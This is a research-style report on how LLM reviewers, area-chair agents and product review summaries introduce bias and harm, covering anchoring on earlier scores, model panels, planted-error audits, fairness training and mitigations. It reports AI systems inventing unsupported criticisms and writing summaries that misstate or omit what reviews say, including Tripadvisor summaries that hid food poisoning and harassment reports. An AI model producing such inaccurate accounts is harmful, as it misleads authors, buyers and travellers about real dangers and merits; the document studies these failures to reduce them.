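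The program chair rarely overruled the area chair. With the plain prompt, the two agreed in 933 of 944 cases. With the longer prompt, which included an instruction to overrule recommendations that merely counted votes, they still agreed in 891 of 939. A likely reason is that each model played both roles and so tended to read the same reviews in the same way. Lack of information cannot explain the agreement, because the program chair had the paper and every review. The experiment does not show whether a program chair from another company's model would intervene more often.

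The models did better when they could check a claim against a record. In another part of RI-Bench, they wrote rulings on US Supreme Court cases in which one side's argument contained a false statement about the case's history. Only 2.9% of the rulings repeated it, although the models may have remembered the real cases. But when they wrote reports for parliamentary committees, 47% of the witness claims they cited appeared without either of the two limitations the witness had stated.

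### LLM-assisted and generated meta-reviews at ICLR

Human area chairs who use LLMs also decide slightly differently from those who don't. For ICLR 2024 and 2025, Sharma and colleagues compared papers with similar reviewer ratings, using the regression

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₁M + β₂D + β₃L + research area

P is the probability of acceptance, M is the average rating, and D is the standard deviation of the ratings. L is 1 if the meta-review was LLM-assisted and 0 if not.

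The estimate for β₃ is 0.214, so an LLM-assisted meta-review is associated with about 24% higher odds of acceptance (e^0.214 ≈ 1.24), which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. This effect is small compared with that of the ratings. With β₁ at 3.327, a 0.06-point increase in a paper's average rating would raise the odds by the same amount. The reported 95% interval for β₃, 0.204 to 0.224, looks too narrow for fewer than 20,000 papers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

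The LLM may not be the cause. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use LLMs mainly to write up acceptances, where summarising is enough, and write rejections themselves. Lenient area chairs may also be more likely to use an LLM.

Meta-reviews written entirely by an LLM were much harsher. GPT-4o read the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers, but not the papers themselves, and recommended accepting 44 (19.1%). The conference accepted those 44 and 63 others that GPT-4o would have rejected, for a total of 107 (46.5%).

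One possible reason is that GPT-4o applied the rating scale literally. The form describes an 8 as "accept", but reviewers usually give an 8 only to very good papers. The model's instructions included the official scale but not this convention. The human area chairs evidently did not just adopt such verdicts, since their LLM-assisted meta-reviews were more lenient than the human-written ones.

In the same study, GPT-4o was a lenient reviewer and gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. A strict area chair would not fix this, because when nearly all papers have similar ratings, a higher bar rejects more of them but does not help to pick out the better ones.

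### Earlier scores influence later judges

An LLM that sees an earlier score may be pulled toward it instead of judging the text afresh. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*, and it affects people too. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight LLMs for it with 20 fixed texts, such as summaries, stories and answers to factual questions. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 counting as a pass.

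In the baseline condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the anchored condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew this score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. They collected 185,271 valid responses across these two conditions and a third in which the prompt mentioned only the revision.

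| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models, all but Llama 3.1 8B, gave clearly lower scores in the anchored condition. Chance could explain the two increases in the pass rate.

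The presence of an earlier score seems to matter more than how low it was. On one writing task, GPT-4.1 gave a 5 with a probability of 0.93 in the baseline condition, but almost always gave a 4 when the prompt included an earlier score, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have been reacting to a previous judge's rejection of the text rather than to the particular number. The prompt also contained an attempt number, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the score.

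A second experiment tested directly whether a later model corrects an earlier one. It used 441 marketing messages that people had labelled by whether they followed the rules. An older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it did not see the wrong label, but only 11.3% when it did. On the 219 messages the classifier had got right, seeing a wrong label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

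Simple instructions gave mixed results. On one summary, the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.63 points with an instruction to reason step by step, and 0.46 with an instruction to ignore the earlier score. On the marketing messages, the instruction to ignore the earlier score prevented the average loss of accuracy.

How far this applies to peer review is uncertain. None of the texts were research papers, and the earlier scores were meaningless by design, whereas a reviewer's rating is evidence that an area chair should consider. The three-stage pipeline keeps ratings out of its prompts, which rules out this effect. In RI-Bench, however, the models followed the majority almost as often when the reviews had no scores, so omitting scores does not make a later stage independent.

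### Panels that agree without becoming more accurate

A panel of models from different companies should be harder to mislead than a single area chair if its members make different mistakes. In December 2026, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues published a test of this idea using 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. According to The Cat Anomaly's news column *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), they used eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi.

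Even combined, the eight reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. The eight models' ratings together agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, which is about the number who usually review a conference paper.

After the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but did not match human ratings any better. Suppose three models rate a paper 5, 6 and 7, and human reviewers give it a 4. If all three models then give it a 6, they agree perfectly, but their average distance from the human rating is still 2 points. Someone who saw only the final ratings might mistake the agreement for accuracy.

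Wei and colleagues also had nine models act as adjudicators and decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. After reading the AI reviews, all nine voted to accept one paper that the conference had rejected, but most voted to reject it after reading the human reviews.

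The comparison favours the human reviews because the conferences used those same reviews to make their decisions. Adjudicators who read them would probably agree with the conferences' decisions more often even if the AI reviews were equally good. The result is stronger evidence about unanimity, because it shows that nine models can all reach the same verdict and still differ from the conference on about one submission in nine.

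Human opinion is also an inconsistent standard. Guo found that among 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. The low overlap between human reviews indicates that reviewers often miss each other's points as well. The main count of missed weaknesses also gave the models no credit for valid points that only they raised. The 33% to 47% range therefore shows that a panel cannot replace human reviewers' observations, but it does not show that a panel finds fewer problems overall.

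Baumann and colleagues describe a "hivemind effect" in ICLR 2026 reviews, in which AI reviewers agree too much with each other, both on the same paper and across different papers. But when Leysen and colleagues had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers, the rank correlations between models were only 0.15 to 0.66, so the models often disagreed about which papers were better. These findings are compatible because models can make similar comments and keep to the same narrow range of scores while ranking the papers quite differently.

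### Pooling the errors that models find

The best results for panels come from tests that combine the errors found by several models without taking a vote. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Some were false or altered statements, and others were deletions, such as a sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main measure. Several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, along with two commercial review tools, then reviewed the papers.

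| System or combination | Errors found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Weakest single system (Reviewer3, a commercial tool) | 30 |
| Best single system (GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort) | 71 |
| All general-purpose models together | 91 |
| All systems together | 93 |

The gain came from using different systems. Running the same model three times found no further errors, probably because each run tended to miss the same ones.

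All seven errors that no system found were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had reported their results selectively, but none of the systems did. An area chair who reads only a summary may likewise fail to notice that an objection is missing.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The eleven systems with published results made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many were probably duplicates, and some will have concerned genuine flaws in the original papers, but somebody would still have to sort through them all. An LLM decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than errors in ordinary papers.

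For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. On unaltered copies, most of the twelve systems they tested had a false-positive rate below 10%. This rate covers clear factual objections, not judgements such as whether a result is important.

One of the twelve was the researchers' own multi-agent system, Skepthical. Two models from different companies each write a report on general problems, and a model from a third company merges the reports. Other agents check the mathematics, the numbers and the citations. The table compares Skepthical with the best single model, which was GPT-5.5 with a long, detailed prompt.

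| Papers | Skepthical | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 70.6% of errors found | 61.3% of errors found |
| Machine learning | 76.7% of errors found | 81.1% of errors found |

Only the astrophysics difference is statistically significant. The choice of model mattered far more than the number of agents. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

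Extra stages helped most when they brought in new evidence. Skepthical, which retrieves and reads the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers when it only read them, and 91.1% when it could also run code. Such tools give a later stage a reason to overrule an earlier one, which a second chair does not get from rereading the same reviews.

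### Facts, votes and shared preferences

Pooling works well for factual errors because only one model needs to find each error. If five models each miss an error 40% of the time, and their misses are independent, all five miss it only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). Real models' misses overlap more than this, but the gain in Litvak's results is still large.

Neither averaging nor voting removes a preference that all the models share, such as the one for higher-ranked universities in the nine-model audit. Pooling reduces bias only where the models' preferences differ in direction, as they did on authors' gender.

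The way a panel's reviews are combined into a decision can also undo the benefit of pooling. The extra errors a panel catches are ones that some of its members miss, so they often appear in only one or two reviews. An area-chair agent that sides with the majority is most likely to set aside these errors. Suppose one model in a panel of four notices that the leak-detection paper tested its method on some of the training data. The paper may still be accepted if the other three reviews describe the experiments as convincing.

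## What harm can a generated evaluation do, and to whom?

A generated evaluation can harm people through its words or through the decisions it influences. An insulting review may upset an author even when it doesn't change the decision, and politeness doesn't prevent a review from keeping a paper from being published. Product evaluations do harm mostly through decisions, because they may lead buyers to choose something dangerous or avoid something good.

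Researchers have counted insults in human reviews and measured how summaries affect what people say they would buy. But claims about how generated reviews affect careers and the way authors write still rest mostly on argument.

### Insults and false charges

A meta-review system takes the reviewers' comments as input, including any insults. Gerwing, Allen Gerwing and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying professionalism in peer review*, examined 1,491 sets of comments by human reviewers in ecology and behavioural medicine, where each set was everything one reviewer wrote in one round of review. In 12% of the sets, the reviewer demeaned the authors or their work, or commented on a personal characteristic such as their sex or native language. One comment included the phrase "as is common from research from China".

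In 2% of the sets, the reviewer alleged that the authors had used questionable research practices, such as deliberately ignoring earlier work. Gerwing and colleagues attribute all these accusations to misunderstandings or differences of opinion about methods, but also say they could not assess whether the accusations were accurate.

Some reviewers criticised papers for faults they did not have. Six early-career researchers supplied 571 of the sets, and 22% of these contained a false statement about something the paper made clear, such as a complaint that the sample size was missing. Most of these came from one researcher, who made false statements in 52% of their own sets. For the other five, the share was between 0% and 13%.

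The remaining sets came from Publons, a website where reviewers could choose to post their reviews, and every paper in the sample eventually appeared in a journal. The true rates could therefore differ, especially for unpublished papers.

*Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM* (Silbiger and Stubler, 2019) surveyed 1,106 scientists in 46 countries, and 58% said they had received at least one unprofessional review. The likelihood of receiving one did not differ significantly between groups defined by gender and race, but the reported effects did. The estimated probability of reporting no resulting doubt about one's scientific ability was 40% for white men, 30% for men of colour, 23% for women of colour and non-binary people of colour, and 20% for white women and white non-binary people. Women of colour and non-binary people of colour were the most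 likely to report the greatest delay to their careers (20%).

The respondents were volunteers who judged the effects on themselves. They answered questions about their gender and race first, which may have influenced their later answers. If the differences are real, a meta-review system that repeats insults equally often for all authors would still harm some groups more than others.

None of these figures covers generated reviews. The cardiology comparison described earlier found no significant difference in politeness between human and generated reviews, which suggests that LLMs are not ruder than people. But LLMs do sometimes produce condescending remarks. Gemini, for example, treated an affiliation with a Nigerian university as a sign of possible resource constraints.

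Invented faults are probably more common than false accusations of misconduct. Guo's figures imply that a typical review by Claude Opus 5.5 contains four or five criticisms that the reviewed paper does not support, if GPT-6.1 Sol checked them correctly. There is no comparable figure for false accusations, but an LLM could plausibly make such an accusation, for instance by describing the overlapping data in the leak-detection paper as deliberate.

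Summaries of customer reviews can also contain offensive text. The AI Incident Database's *Amazon product review* lists an allegation from March 2025 that Amazon's summary of reviews of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* called the book "a true work of art".

### One insult, three outcomes

Suppose the second reviewer of the leak-detection paper had written, "The authors clearly never learned statistics, so there are no error bars." The sentence combines an insult with a valid request. The three-stage pipeline could copy the insult, soften it or drop it, as in these invented outputs.

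| Outcome | After extraction | After consolidation | In the meta-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | The whole sentence | "The authors lack training in statistics and give no error bars." | "The experiments cover four cities, but the authors lack training in statistics." |
| Softened | The whole sentence | "The statistical analysis lacks rigour." | "The experiments cover four cities but lack statistical rigour." |
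| Dropped | "there are no error bars" | "Error bars are missing." | "The experiments cover four cities but lack error bars." |

Copying makes the insult worse, because one person's guess about the authors now looks like the view of all the reviewers.

Softening a hostile reviewer's complaint about missing error bars to "lack statistical rigour" makes it sound professional but may hurt the paper's chances more. The authors could add error bars in an afternoon, but the softened wording casts doubt on the whole study and gives them nothing specific to answer. The area chair also can't see that the criticism came from a hostile reviewer.

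Dropping the insult is best for the authors, as long as the request for error bars remains. But it also hides the reviewer's hostility, which might have been a reason to give their score less weight.

*Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (Luo, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs can improve the tone of such sentences. Human evaluators preferred the LLM's revision of a toxic sentence in 80% of cases. But a better tone does not make a criticism fair. The study's broad definition of toxicity includes vague criticisms such as "The analysis is shallow" as well as personal attacks. The softened sentence in the table would probably count as toxic because it is vague.

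It is unknown how often a pipeline copies, softens or drops an insult. Luo and colleagues classified 131 of their 313 test sentences as toxic, but students had first picked out sentences that looked toxic, so this share does not show how common toxic sentences are in reviews.

### Lost acceptances and wrong summaries

The experiments on authors' names, AI disclosure and model versions show that a generated review can change whether a paper would be accepted. None of them followed the authors afterwards, so the harm to careers is a reasonable inference from the importance of publications. A rejection usually delays a paper by months, which matters more to a doctoral student about to apply for jobs than to a professor with a permanent post.

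There is slightly more evidence on how area chairs might use a wrong summary. For *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 area chairs in 2023 and showed them sketches of possible AI tools. Twelve thought a generated summary of the reviews would be useful if faithful. Six worried it might invent content or fail to convey how much each argument mattered. Many feared area chairs would become lazy and base their meta-reviews on the summary alone. One asked who would be responsible if the software misclassified an argument and led to a wrong decision.

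The risk to authors probably depends on how much time their area chair spends on the paper. Some of the area chairs interviewed spent about ten minutes on a paper, while others spent several hours. An area chair who reads the paper and all the reviews is more likely to notice a mistake in the summary than one who spends ten minutes.

The area chairs gave these opinions without having used the tools, but an experiment on shopping indirectly supports them. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people researched products with either an ordinary search engine or an LLM-based one. The two groups' decisions were about equally accurate when the LLM's information was reliable, but people relied too much on the LLM when it was wrong. Area chairs may be harder to mislead, because they know more about their subject than most shoppers know about a product.

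A shared summary can also make people's errors more alike. Bhargava and colleagues argue from a theoretical model that reviewers who rely on the same AI assessment become less independent. If that assessment did not mention the overlap in the leak-detection data, three reviewers might approve the paper for the same wrong reason, and the area chair might take their agreement as strong evidence.

### Writing for the model

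Authors who know about the biases described earlier have reason to adapt their papers to an LLM reviewer, for example by polishing the style, shortening the appendix and saying little about AI.

There is therefore good evidence that these incentives exist, but little on whether authors respond to them. Some probably do, since authors already tailor their writing to the people who judge them. One area chair told Arous and colleagues that authors are polite to reviewers but "mean" when they write to the area chair, because they want to discredit the reviewers.

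Readers would suffer much of the harm. If the leak-detection paper no longer included the appendix with its microphone settings, a water company could not reproduce the method.

### How summaries change what people buy

Experiments have directly measured how summaries affect people's ratings of products. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people in the United States rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash, on a five-point scale. Participants saw the seller's description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews in either order, and rated the product after each step. The researchers reversed the judgements in real Amazon summaries by hand, so the positive and negative versions covered the same features.

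The table shows how far participants' attitudes towards the product moved, on average, in the direction of the summary. The values, calculated from the study's regression coefficients, are for a participant with an average previous rating.

| Position of the summary | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.30 points | 1.48 points |
| After the reviews | 0.16 points | 0.62 points |

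Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, and the order mattered a great deal. The results for purchase intent were similar. The seller's description may explain part of the difference, because it probably left more room for ratings to fall than to rise.

When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people trusted the reviews more. In these cases, reading the summary left 46% of attitude ratings unchanged, while reading the reviews left only 23% unchanged. Reading the reviews can correct the impression left by a misleading summary. But the experiment showed everyone both, whereas a shopper can stop after the summary, which Amazon places above the reviews. The participants also didn't buy anything, but imagined buying the products as a favour for a friend.

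UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a smaller experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or LLM summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

Alessa and colleagues chose summaries with extreme changes in tone, for example from negative to positive. In their data, only 1.4% to 2.2% of the summaries of Amazon reviews changed from negative to positive, depending on the model. The 32-point difference therefore shows the effect a badly distorted summary can have, and the average effect of LLM summaries is probably much smaller.

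An overly positive summary can eventually hurt the business it describes. *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of the Chinese travel site Ctrip, where hotel ratings fell and became more varied after the site introduced AI summaries. In a separate randomised experiment, positively slanted summaries raised travellers' expectations. Guests' disappointment could explain the lower ratings, although other changes on the site or in the hotels might also have contributed.

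### What sellers complain about

Sellers began to complain soon after Amazon introduced its summaries in August 2023. A Bloomberg report, published in The Star as *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023), compared summaries with the reviews they summarized.

| Product | Total ratings or reviews | Complaints about the feature | Did the summary mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
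| Board game | Over 500 | 4 (ease of use) | Yes |
| Tennis balls | Over 4,300 | 7 (smell) | Yes |
| Mason jars | Over 3,000 | 16 (rust) | Yes |
| Backpack | 21,315 | Over 900 (cheap straps) | No |

The first three summaries mentioned complaints from fewer than 1% of customers, which is unfair to the sellers. The backpack summary left out a complaint from more than 4%, which is unfair to buyers. Bloomberg examined only dozens of summaries and did not report how often either error occurred. Amazon replied that the summaries were increasing sellers' sales and that it had heard few concerns.

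A seller wrote on Amazon's seller forum that an AI-generated summary reflected seven of almost 500 reviews and that sales had fallen to about 20% of their earlier level (*AI generated feedback summary is obviously wrong. What can/should a seller do?*). Another seller complained that the summary highlighted a packaging problem from 2021 that the seller had fixed the same year (*AI review COMPLETELY inaccurate*). These accounts are unverified, and sales can fall for other reasons.

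Honest sellers may also lose out to dishonest ones. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) describes Amazon's system as a pipeline that extracts frequent keywords, determines the sentiment about each one, and writes a paragraph from the results. Only reviews that mention a chosen keyword count towards its sentiment. Fake reviews tend to be more positive than genuine ones. They also tend to be longer and more alike, so they mention the common keywords more often.

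Suppose a product has 80 genuine reviews and 20 fake ones. Of the genuine reviews, 8 praise the product's quality and 8 criticize it. All 20 fake reviews praise it. The system then finds that 28 of the 36 comments on quality are positive, or 78%, although only 50% of the genuine ones are. A summary that praises the quality would still be grounded in the reviews.

Zhai and Ching found that Amazon's summaries were more positive for products likely to have fake reviews, even after accounting for star ratings and product category. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of these products improved by around 20%, while the ranks of products sold by Amazon, which rarely have fake reviews, worsened by around 10%. Zhai and Ching had to infer which products were likely to have fake reviews, and other differences between the groups could have affected sales. However, the bias in the summaries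 disappeared among expensive products, for which fake reviews cost more to buy, which is consistent with fake reviews causing the bias.

### When a danger disappears

The most serious risk to buyers is that a summary leaves out a danger because few reviews mention it. In *The hidden dangers behind Tripadvisor's AI hotel summaries*, Pasola investigated this for Which?, a British consumer organisation. Reviews of a resort in Cape Verde mentioned food poisoning 102 times, and 14 of its recent one- and two-star reviews said that at least one guest had fallen seriously ill. Tripadvisor's AI summary called the resort's cleanliness "spotless". The hotel company says its hotels in Cape Verde follow strict hygiene standards.

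Several reviewers of a hotel in Turkey reported sexual harassment by staff, and two said that an employee had followed their daughters. The summary described the service as friendly and mentioned only "Lapses in service noted by a few". This is a real example of the softening described above, and it hid a warning from future guests.

Tripadvisor told Which? that its summaries highlight what reviewers mention most often, so they may omit serious but rare problems. It also said it automatically withholds summaries where travellers warn about incidents such as death, drugging or sexual assault. Yet both hotels had summaries when Which? looked.

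Suppose five of 1,000 reviewers say a phone charger caught fire, and the summary leaves out the fires because it includes only topics that at least 2% of reviews mention. If another 20,000 people buy the charger and the rate stays the same, about 100 will have a fire. Reviewers are not a random sample of buyers, so the true number could be much lower, but even a few fires would matter more to a buyer than several hundred comments about charging speed.

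Pasola's examples prove that such omissions happen on a major site, but not how common they are. To estimate that, researchers would need to search a random sample of listings for safety complaints and count how many of the complaints appear in the summaries.

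## Which measures reduce bias and harm, and how well do they work?

Some measures reduce particular biases, but none makes an LLM's reviews or summaries fair in every respect. Hiding the authors' names is easy and stops a model from reacting to them, unless it recognises the paper. Special training has made summaries of product reviews more balanced, but its developers did not test it on reviews of papers. In two large randomised trials, feedback to reviewers and limits on their use of LLMs changed the reviews slightly, with no clear effect on which papers the conferences accepted. Operators have to test the whole system to find out whether it is biased, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

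### Removing information from the input

Before a paper reaches the model, software can delete author names, universities, email addresses and acknowledgements, and replace phrases such as "our earlier work" with neutral wording. This takes almost no effort, and double-blind conferences already require authors to do most of it. It should remove most of the small advantage that authors get from a famous university and the larger one they get from a long publication list.

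A model may still work out who wrote the paper. As described earlier, some models recognise papers with a public history, even from the title alone. Rewriting the title and abstract can prevent this but can also introduce mistakes into the text under review. New papers also contain clues, such as unusually frequent self-citation or a dataset that only one group has, and a model with web search may find a copy with the names on it. Operators can ask the model to name the authors and set aside the papers it recognises, although a wrong guess does not rule out partial recognition.

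Operators should keep the removed information in a separate file. For example, they need to know who wrote each review to check whether a summary covers women's and men's reviews equally.

Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring statements about AI use but consider withholding them from AI reviewers. In their experiment, the statement alone lowered some ratings, so withholding it would probably prevent the penalty. However, they compared each disclosure with a statement that the authors had used no AI, and did not test papers with no statement at all. Other parts of a paper can also mention AI use, and the AI reviewers noticed that the inserted statement did not match the rest of the text in a few papers. Another drawback is that a reviewer that does not know an AI agent ran the experiments has less reason to examine the code closely.

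Biases that come from the content remain, such as the focus on the appendix. Operators could withhold the appendix too, but the model might then criticise authors for leaving out details that are in the appendix.

### Stricter instructions

LLM reviewers are often too generous, so an obvious remedy is to tell them to be strict. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-5 mini on papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The main prompt told the model to be critical and included, for each possible rating, one reference paper that had received that rating from every human reviewer. The study compared this prompt with two others, one without reference papers and one that asked for a tough evaluator.

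The first four rows of the table show how often the model gave each rating. The last two follow from those percentages.

| | Without reference papers | With reference papers | Tough evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 8 | 66% | 50% | 7% |
| Rating of 6 | 31% | 32% | 73% |
| Rating of 5 | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| Rating of 3 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Average rating | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Chance that two random papers get the same rating | 53% | 38% | 56% |

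With the tough prompt, the most common rating fell from 8 to 6, but the ratings were just as tightly clustered. A uniform drop does not help a conference that accepts a fixed share of papers, and the percentages do not show whether the ranking of the papers improved.

Reference papers spread the ratings more widely, which helps only if the better papers get the higher ratings. Even with them, GPT-5 mini gave 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected at least a 5, the acceptance threshold that Zhu and colleagues derived. Reference papers also make the prompt much longer, adding six papers for ICLR's scale and ten for NeurIPS's.

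*AI-Driven Scholarly Peer Review via Persistent Workflow Prompting, Meta-Prompting, and Meta-Reasoning* (Markhasin, 2025) combined a deliberately negative persona with detailed review steps for chemistry papers. The model identified major flaws in the method of a test paper, but this was the only paper tested, so the result does not show how often the same prompt would produce false criticism of a sound paper. The list of duties for area-chair agents had a related drawback. It made the agents less likely to follow vague majorities but more likely to overrule well-argued ones.

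### Fairness instructions and simple settings

In a 2023 study released with the FairSumm software package, Zhang and colleagues tested three simple ways to make GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries fairer. Two of them change only how the model generates text, and they tried both on the tweets about the allergy drug Claritin.

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, led to fewer unfair summaries but made the text less readable. Three-sentence summaries were the fairest, ahead of five-sentence ones. One-sentence summaries were the least fair, probably because one sentence has little room for a second point of view.

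The third remedy adds a definition of fairness to the prompt. The table shows the results without and with it. The share of unfair summaries is calculated using the 80% rule described earlier.

| Source texts | Unfair summaries | Average shortfall per group (percentage points) | Unevenness of the shortfall across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin tweets | 51.1% → 47.5% | 7.53 → 7.18 | 0.17 → 0.98 |
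| Yelp reviews | 21.8% → 21.7% | 3.01 → 2.98 | 1.25 → 1.27 |
| Election tweets | 72.7% → 67.0% | 5.00 → 4.35 | 0.54 → 1.03 |

The definition helped a little with the tweets and hardly at all with the Yelp reviews. On the Claritin tweets, the total shortfall shrank, but a larger share of what remained fell on one gender, so an average can improve while the outcome for one group gets worse.

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi later found that fairness prompts can also make summaries worse. They had an evaluator model compare summaries written with and without such a prompt. For Gemma 2 9B, summaries written with the prompt lost more often than they won, by 43 percentage points on fluency and 51 on both relevance and factual accuracy. The margin was 15 to 24 points for Llama 3.1 8B and at most 6 for Mistral 7B.

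### Training a model to write fairer summaries

Training can change a model's habits without relying on an instruction in every prompt. FairPO, which Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi published in 2025, teaches a model from pairs of fairer and less fair summaries:

1. The model summarises a set of reviews. Software measures how well the summary covers each group, such as positive and negative reviews, and finds the most overrepresented and the most underrepresented group.
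2. The model writes two more summaries from slightly altered input. For one, the software first removes a random tenth of the reviews, all from the overrepresented group. For the other, it removes a tenth from the underrepresented group. In a set of eight reviews, a tenth is about one review.
3. The software compares all three summaries by their equal coverage value, for which lower is fairer. The fairest becomes the preferred summary, S₁, and the least fair becomes the rejected one, S₂.
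4. Training makes the model more likely to write S₁ and less likely to write S₂.

The last step adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for training a model on better and worse answers. FairPO minimises

σ(−m) · β · [w₂ · log(π(S₂) / π₀(S₂)) − w₁ · log(π(S₁) / π₀(S₁))]

Here π is a summary's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. The margin m measures how far training has raised the probability of S₁ relative to S₂. The factor σ(−m) shrinks as m grows, so training concentrates on pairs the model does not yet distinguish well.

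The weights w₁ and w₂ are the main change to DPO, and they target bias that persists across many summaries. During training, the software tracks how strongly recent summaries overrepresented each group (O) and underrepresented it (U). For each group, the weight of a preferred summary is

2 / (1 + (O / U)^(C/τ))

where C is positive if this summary overrepresents the group and negative if it underrepresents it, and τ controls how strongly the weight reacts. Suppose recent summaries have underrepresented complaints twice as strongly as they have overrepresented them, so O/U = 0.5. A preferred summary that gives complaints extra coverage, with C/τ = 1, gets a weight of 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33. One that neglects them, with C/τ = −1, gets 2/3 ≈ 0.67. The software averages these weights over all groups. For rejected summaries it uses U/O instead, so that summaries which worsen the imbalance count more.

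Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi trained three small open models on Amazon reviews and two sets of tweets, with 1,000 training examples from each. The table gives the Amazon results in percentage points. The first number is equal coverage, the typical imbalance within one summary. The second is coverage parity, the imbalance that remains after averaging over all summaries.

| Model | Before training | Fairness prompt | Ordinary DPO | FairPO |
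|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.95 / 1.89 | 7.42 / 1.64 | 7.23 / 1.27 | 6.87 / 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.36 / 2.83 | 7.74 / 1.92 | 7.20 / 1.82 | 6.32 / 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.32 / 2.48 | 7.28 / 1.16 | 6.90 / 0.91 | 6.18 / 0.44 |

FairPO cut persistent imbalance, the tendency to favour the same kind of review across summaries, by about 80%, but it cut the imbalance within a typical summary by only 14% to 26%. This is a clear gain for a shopping site as a whole, but a seller has only one summary per product, and it may still be unbalanced.

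Crowdworkers compared 30 pairs of summaries and judged FairPO's fairer in 18 cases and ordinary DPO's fairer in 9. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi report this difference as significant, but a two-sided sign test that excludes ties gives a p-value of about 0.12. The evaluator model's judgments showed no loss of quality from FairPO.

FairPO training needs only one graphics processor, but it requires access to the model's weights and a group label for every source text. Each run covered a single type of text. If applied to research papers, FairPO could teach a model to give a mistaken objection as much attention as a correct one, because it rewards equal coverage.

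### Checks on the output

After the model has written a summary, software can measure how well it covers each group and flag large gaps. This is practical for products with hundreds of reviews and known star ratings. For a paper, each reviewer may be a group of one, and a meta-review can pass the check while omitting the decisive objection. For example, if the leak-detection meta-review repeats the third reviewer's remark about Section 3 but omits the overlap between training and test data, the check still counts that reviewer as covered.

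A more useful check would list every separate criticism in the reviews, look for each one in the meta-review, and show the area chair those that are missing. An LLM would probably have to compile the list, ideally not the LLM used in the pipeline, because two different LLMs are less likely to miss the same points. For products and hotels, a separate search of the reviews for fires, injuries and assaults could catch dangers that the summary omits because too few reviewers mention them.

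**Filters for abusive language** can flag harmless text, such as a review that quotes offensive posts from a paper on hate speech, and can miss a false accusation made in polite language. Even a fairly accurate filter produces many false alarms when the problem is rare. The table shows how a hypothetical filter that detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would perform at the rates of demeaning comments and accusations that Gerwing and colleagues found in human reviews.

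| In 1,000 sets of comments | Real cases | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning comments | 120 | 108 | 44 | 29% |
| Accusations | 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |

Deleting every flagged sentence would therefore remove many legitimate ones and could remove a valid objection along with an insult. Asking the reviewer to rephrase the sentence, or having a person check it, is safer.

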